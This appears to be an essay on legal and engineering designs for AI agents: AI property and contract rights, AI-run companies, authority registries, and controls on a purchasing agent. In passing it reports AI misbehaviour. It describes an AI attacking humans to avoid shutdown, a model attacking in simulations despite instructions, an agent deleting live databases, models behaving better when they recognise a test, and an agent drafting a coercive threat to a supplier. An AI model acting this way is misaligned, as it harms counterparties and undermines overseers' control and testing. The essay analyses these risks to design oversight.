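An AI could also own money and answer for its own promises. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, in order to prevent a catastrophic conflict between those systems and humans. They have in mind systems that match humans at most work and have their own goals.

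The argument starts with a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. The AI has reason to expect an attack because, under current law, its developer owns it and can shut it down or reprogram it if its goals aren't quite what the developer wanted. Threatening to punish the AI for misbehavior does little to deter it when it already expects to be shut down.

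Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not solve this, because AIs would doubt the promise. Humans would lose something each time they honored it. There may also be no terms that both sides would accept. Suppose humans keep AIs working for them but treat them better than they otherwise would. AIs must get more than 1,000 to prefer this to fighting, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving AIs alone. If humans start with 5,000, they can give up 1,500 and meet both conditions, but if they start with 3,999, no transfer works.

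A contract not to attack wouldn't be credible, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3 for a completed trade and 1 for no trade. A side that cheats gets 5 if there is no contract. Under a contract, it has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

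An attack ends trade that could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Both then have reason to keep the peace and continue enforcing contracts.

This calculation gives trades in the distant future the same value as trades today. Discounting future trades would limit the total value of even endless trade, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each side values the next trade at a fraction *d* of the current one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. The two sides could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year if they traded daily, but hardly at all if they traded once a year.

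The argument also requires each side to have some confidence in the other, because Salib and Goldstein accept that a side that expects an attack should still attack. Humans must also have something to sell. An AI that is short of computer chips might hire people even for work it does better itself, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people compete with it for energy.

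Salib and Goldstein's proposal includes property rights because contracts would be of little use to an AI whose owner could confiscate its earnings. The right to sue helps separate promises from threats. They point out that if humans could destroy an AI at will, humans' offers to it would look much more like threats than bargains. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because those rights could let AIs gain power quickly or hide it.

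### Holding the agent itself accountable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply a similar idea to agents more like today's. A court that wants to penalize an AI first has to identify it, which is hard when an agent can copy itself, consult other companies' models and disappear when the task is done. Tracing an action to a responsible human, which they call thin identity, is enough to hold that human liable. Penalizing the AI itself also requires thick identity, which means knowing which group of programs shares the goals behind the action. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

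Arbel and colleagues argue for penalizing the AI because a principal can't prevent everything its agent might do. Walmart should pay for a murder committed by an employee if it encouraged the crime or could easily have stopped it. But Walmart can't watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. They think AI agents are similar, since a user who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

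One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. A court would treat anything signed with the company's digital key as the company's own act. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as in an ordinary corporation.

An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The AI in charge of an A-corp would therefore have reason to avoid paying damages and to share signing powers only with programs whose goals match its own. An A-corp that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent with consistent goals, so nobody would have to settle what counts as one AI.

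Some critics say that software can't fear a penalty. Proponents of A-corps answer that it only has to change its behavior when a penalty gets in the way of its goals. Others object that an AI might behave well only until it was rich enough to stop. Proponents answer that courts could seize assets held openly in an A-corp, and that an AI with a lawful way to earn has less to gain from going rogue. This answer is reassuring only while the AI is too weak to resist the seizure. Critics also worry that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy, and proponents reply that governments could tax them and share out the proceeds.

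### A liable firm or a liable AI

For the purchasing agent, an AI-run company looks worse than a liable manufacturer. Air Canada seemed to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a firm using an A-corp could make that argument truthfully. Arbel and colleagues point out that agency law would still bind a firm that authorized an A-corp to negotiate for it. But if the A-corp bought parts in its own name, the supplier would in effect be dealing with a shell company unless the A-corp had plenty of money. Its owners could also withdraw the money and close the company, which would give them an override with very little liability unless a court reversed the withdrawal.

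An A-corp would also have no manager reviewing most of its decisions, so its threats would depend on how the AI responds to legal penalties. Suppose the A-corp can pay for the harm it threatens. The supplier in the model should then resist only if the penalty would make the AI call off the attack at least 58% of the time. Nobody has measured that rate with real penalties, and in the experiments described earlier, telling agents that they were responsible had mixed effects. Unlike a manager, an AI that did respond to penalties would never be away when an attack was about to start.

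| Who answers | Promises | Unlawful threats | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with an override | Credible if a court can make it pay | Weak if a manager looks in time | A manager can stop the agent |
| A-corp | Credible if it keeps enough money and the AI responds to penalties | Weak on the same conditions | Owners can close the company but don't review most decisions |
| AI with its own rights | Credible for small, repeated trades | Weak while trade is worth more than conflict | Humans can no longer destroy it at will |

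The case for A-corps is stronger where no human could have prevented the harm. A manufacturer can supervise a purchasing agent fairly easily, so it should be directly responsible for the agent's actions. The manufacturer can still adopt the A-corp's best feature, a way for outsiders to check what the agent is allowed to do.

### Authority that a supplier can check

Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry that would list each agent's powers, such as what it may buy, how much it may spend and when its authority expires. The agent would sign its offers with a digital key, and the supplier's software would check the signature against the registry. Websites already prove their identity in a similar way. The software would reject an order beyond the agent's authority, much like a card payment over the limit. A manufacturer can run a checking service on its own website without waiting for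 a national registry.

Suppliers would then have less need to argue about apparent authority. Tight limits also protect the manufacturer when nobody has time to use the override. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. The agent's access token had too many permissions.

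But published limits can reveal the manufacturer's budget. A supplier that knows the agent can spend $100,000 has less reason to accept $70,000. The checking service should therefore only approve or reject a particular order. Even then, a supplier could find a limit below $1 million to within $1,000 in ten tries by halving the range each time, so the manufacturer should allow the check only on a final offer that the agent has signed.

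Some promises should also need a human signature. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026), an insurance-technology executive says that personal AI agents have started calling insurers to shop for cover, but a licensed human still signs. A purchasing agent could work the same way, with a manager signing any promise that requires the supplier to buy equipment.

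### A record of promises and releases

The agent should record each promise's exact words, the person it is owed to, the due date, who may release it and whether it is still open. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, adding one sentence specifying who could release a promise lowered Qwen3.8-27B's rate of wrongly dropped promises from 64% to 37%. But naming that person without recording whether the promise was still open made three of four models more likely to carry out promises that had already been cancelled.

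When agents kept their own record, four of five models stopped carrying out cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the record and a written policy on releases, and 49% with the policy alone. The record should also list who can revive a cancelled promise. Without a policy, five of the six models usually carried out the promise when an uninvolved colleague told them to ignore a valid cancellation.

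The supplier should receive a copy as soon as the agent records a promise. The supplier can then spot anything missing, and the manufacturer can't quietly change the wording later. If a shared record raises the supplier's chance of collecting from 50% to 80%, the bond can fall from $80,000 to $50,000. However, the manufacturer will lose more of the disputes that reach court.

### Stopping unlawful threats

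The manufacturer should forbid its agent to threaten anything unlawful, including breaking a contract. An instruction isn't enough, given that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulations despite being told not to. A separate program should hold any message that links a demand with harm that the manufacturer could cause, even if the agent words it as a warning. The agent also shouldn't have access to accounts it could use to carry out a threat, such as the manufacturer's social media.

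The manufacturer should announce this policy and give suppliers a number to call, since an override protects them much better if they know about it. Suppliers have little reason to believe the announcement if the manufacturer loses nothing by breaking it, so the manufacturer could promise to pay any supplier that receives an unlawful threat. Suppose one supplier in ten would still give in to a demand for $50,000. Each threat would then earn an average of $5,000, and with an 80% chance of enforcement, a payment of $6,250 would cancel the gain. Digital signatures would make it hard for suppliers to fake threats and claim the money, but they would also make it harder to prove a real threat that the agent sent from an unsigned account.

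Law-following AI, a more ambitious approach, means building agents that obey the law even when breaking it would benefit their principal. This would rule out illegal coercion and could also make agreements binding. An agent built only to raise the manufacturer's profits might hide evidence after a broken promise, or move money out of the supplier's reach. A supplier that expects this has little reason to rely on a lawsuit.

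Two companies could therefore agree to use only law-following agents and to instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could check how each company builds its agents. In the model, this would raise *q*, the chance of enforcement, and so make the manager more likely to keep the promise.

Obeying the law wouldn't be enough. The law often lets a company break a contract and pay damages, so a law-following agent might still cancel the order unless its instructions told it to perform. It could also make any lawful threat, however harsh. Where the law is unclear or two countries' laws conflict, its designers would have to decide which interpretation or which country's law it follows. An inspector would have to rely on tests, and some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. The manufacturer would still need a way to override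 the agent, and the supplier someone to sue.

### Remedies the agent may invoke

A manufacturer that gives up unlawful threats still needs a way to respond to faulty parts. The agent can safely reject a bad batch, or withhold payment for faulty items if the contract allows it. A manager should approve any threat to stop buying, and a lawyer should approve any threat to sue. Approval takes time, but it makes the threat more believable because the supplier knows that someone who could have stopped it agreed to it. Managers should approve only threats they are prepared to carry out.

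The agent's message should tell the supplier what it did wrong, what the manufacturer will do and how the supplier can prevent it. If the supplier fixes the problem, the manufacturer should be bound to drop the matter. This assurance strengthens the threat, which is acceptable when the manufacturer demands only what the supplier already owes. The agent shouldn't use a complaint about faulty parts to demand an unrelated price cut.

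Threats to stop buying need a stricter rule, because an accountable principal can make them more credible. The agent may say it has a cheaper offer if it really has one. It shouldn't threaten to leave to reopen an agreed price, especially with a supplier that depends on the manufacturer for most of its sales.

### A specification for the purchasing agent

The table puts these choices together. The dollar limits are illustrative, and the bond and the payment for threats come from the model.

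| Design choice | Rule for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Who answers | The manufacturer, named in full on every order with no disclaimer |
| Authority | Approved parts only, up to $100,000 an order and $500,000 a day. A manager signs anything larger, and any promise that requires the supplier to buy equipment |
| Bond | $65,000 for each promise that requires equipment, in place of other damages. An arbitrator decides claims |
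| Record | Every promise, with an immediate copy to the supplier |
| Release | Only by the supplier's named contact, in writing |
| Unlawful threats | Software holds the message, and the agent can't publish anything. The manufacturer pays $7,000 to a supplier that receives one |
| Lawful remedies | The agent may reject faulty parts and withhold their price. A manager approves threats to stop buying, and a lawyer approves threats to sue |
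| Override | Staff on duty at all hours can cut off the agent's accounts |

Suppose the manufacturer's agent promises a supplier next year's order, and the supplier needs $50,000 of tooling to fill it. A manager signs the promise, the bank holds the bond, and both companies keep a copy. A year later a competitor is cheaper, and keeping the promise would cost the manufacturer $40,000. Canceling would cost it $72,000 on average, made up of $52,000 from the bond (0.8 × $65,000) and $20,000 in reputation, so the manager places the order. If keeping the promise would cost $80,000, the manager cancels, and the supplier receives an average of $52,000, slightly more than it spent on tooling.

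Suppose the agent is behind on its savings target and drafts a message: "Without a discount, your other customers may start hearing about your defect rate." The software holds the message because it links a demand with harm the agent could cause, and a manager deletes it. If the message gets through anyway, the supplier calls the published number, and staff suspend the agent while they investigate.

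### Signs that the design is failing

The clearest warning sign is when a supplier quotes a promise that isn't in the record. Either the agent is making promises without recording them, or someone is impersonating it. Managers should also compare due dates with the orders placed.

Approvals can become automatic. The manufacturer can test for this by occasionally slipping in an order that a careful manager would reject.

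A month without blocked threats may mean that the agent has stopped making them or that the software no longer recognizes them. The manufacturer can test the software by planting threatening drafts. If the software catches all 30 of 30 drafts, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten threats like those. The manufacturer should also look into price cuts that come soon after messages about complaints or canceled orders, since suppliers may have read a threat into wording that the software allowed.

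If suppliers start asking for larger bonds or payment in advance, they probably trust the agent less, whatever the manufacturer's own figures show.

### What the design costs

The design slows down some deals. A supplier with limited capacity may sell it to someone else while the agent waits for a signature, so the manufacturer needs managers who can respond the same day. It must also pay for staff who can suspend the agent at night and on weekends. With 20 bonds outstanding at once, the manufacturer would have $1.3 million on deposit, which would cost it $104,000 a year if it could otherwise earn 8% on that money.

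The firm also loses some bargaining power, because its agent can't bluff about lawsuits or make vague threats, and some suppliers would have given in to these. A firm that deals with many suppliers it can't sue would lose more.

The manufacturer's liability also increases. Without a disclaimer, it has to honor mistakes within the agent's authority, such as an order for ten times as many parts as it needs. The limit on each order caps the loss from a single mistake, and the daily limit caps the total loss from several in one day. In return, suppliers will invest in tooling because they can rely on the agent's promises. For a $200 box of screws, the manufacturer's name and a record of the order are probably enough.
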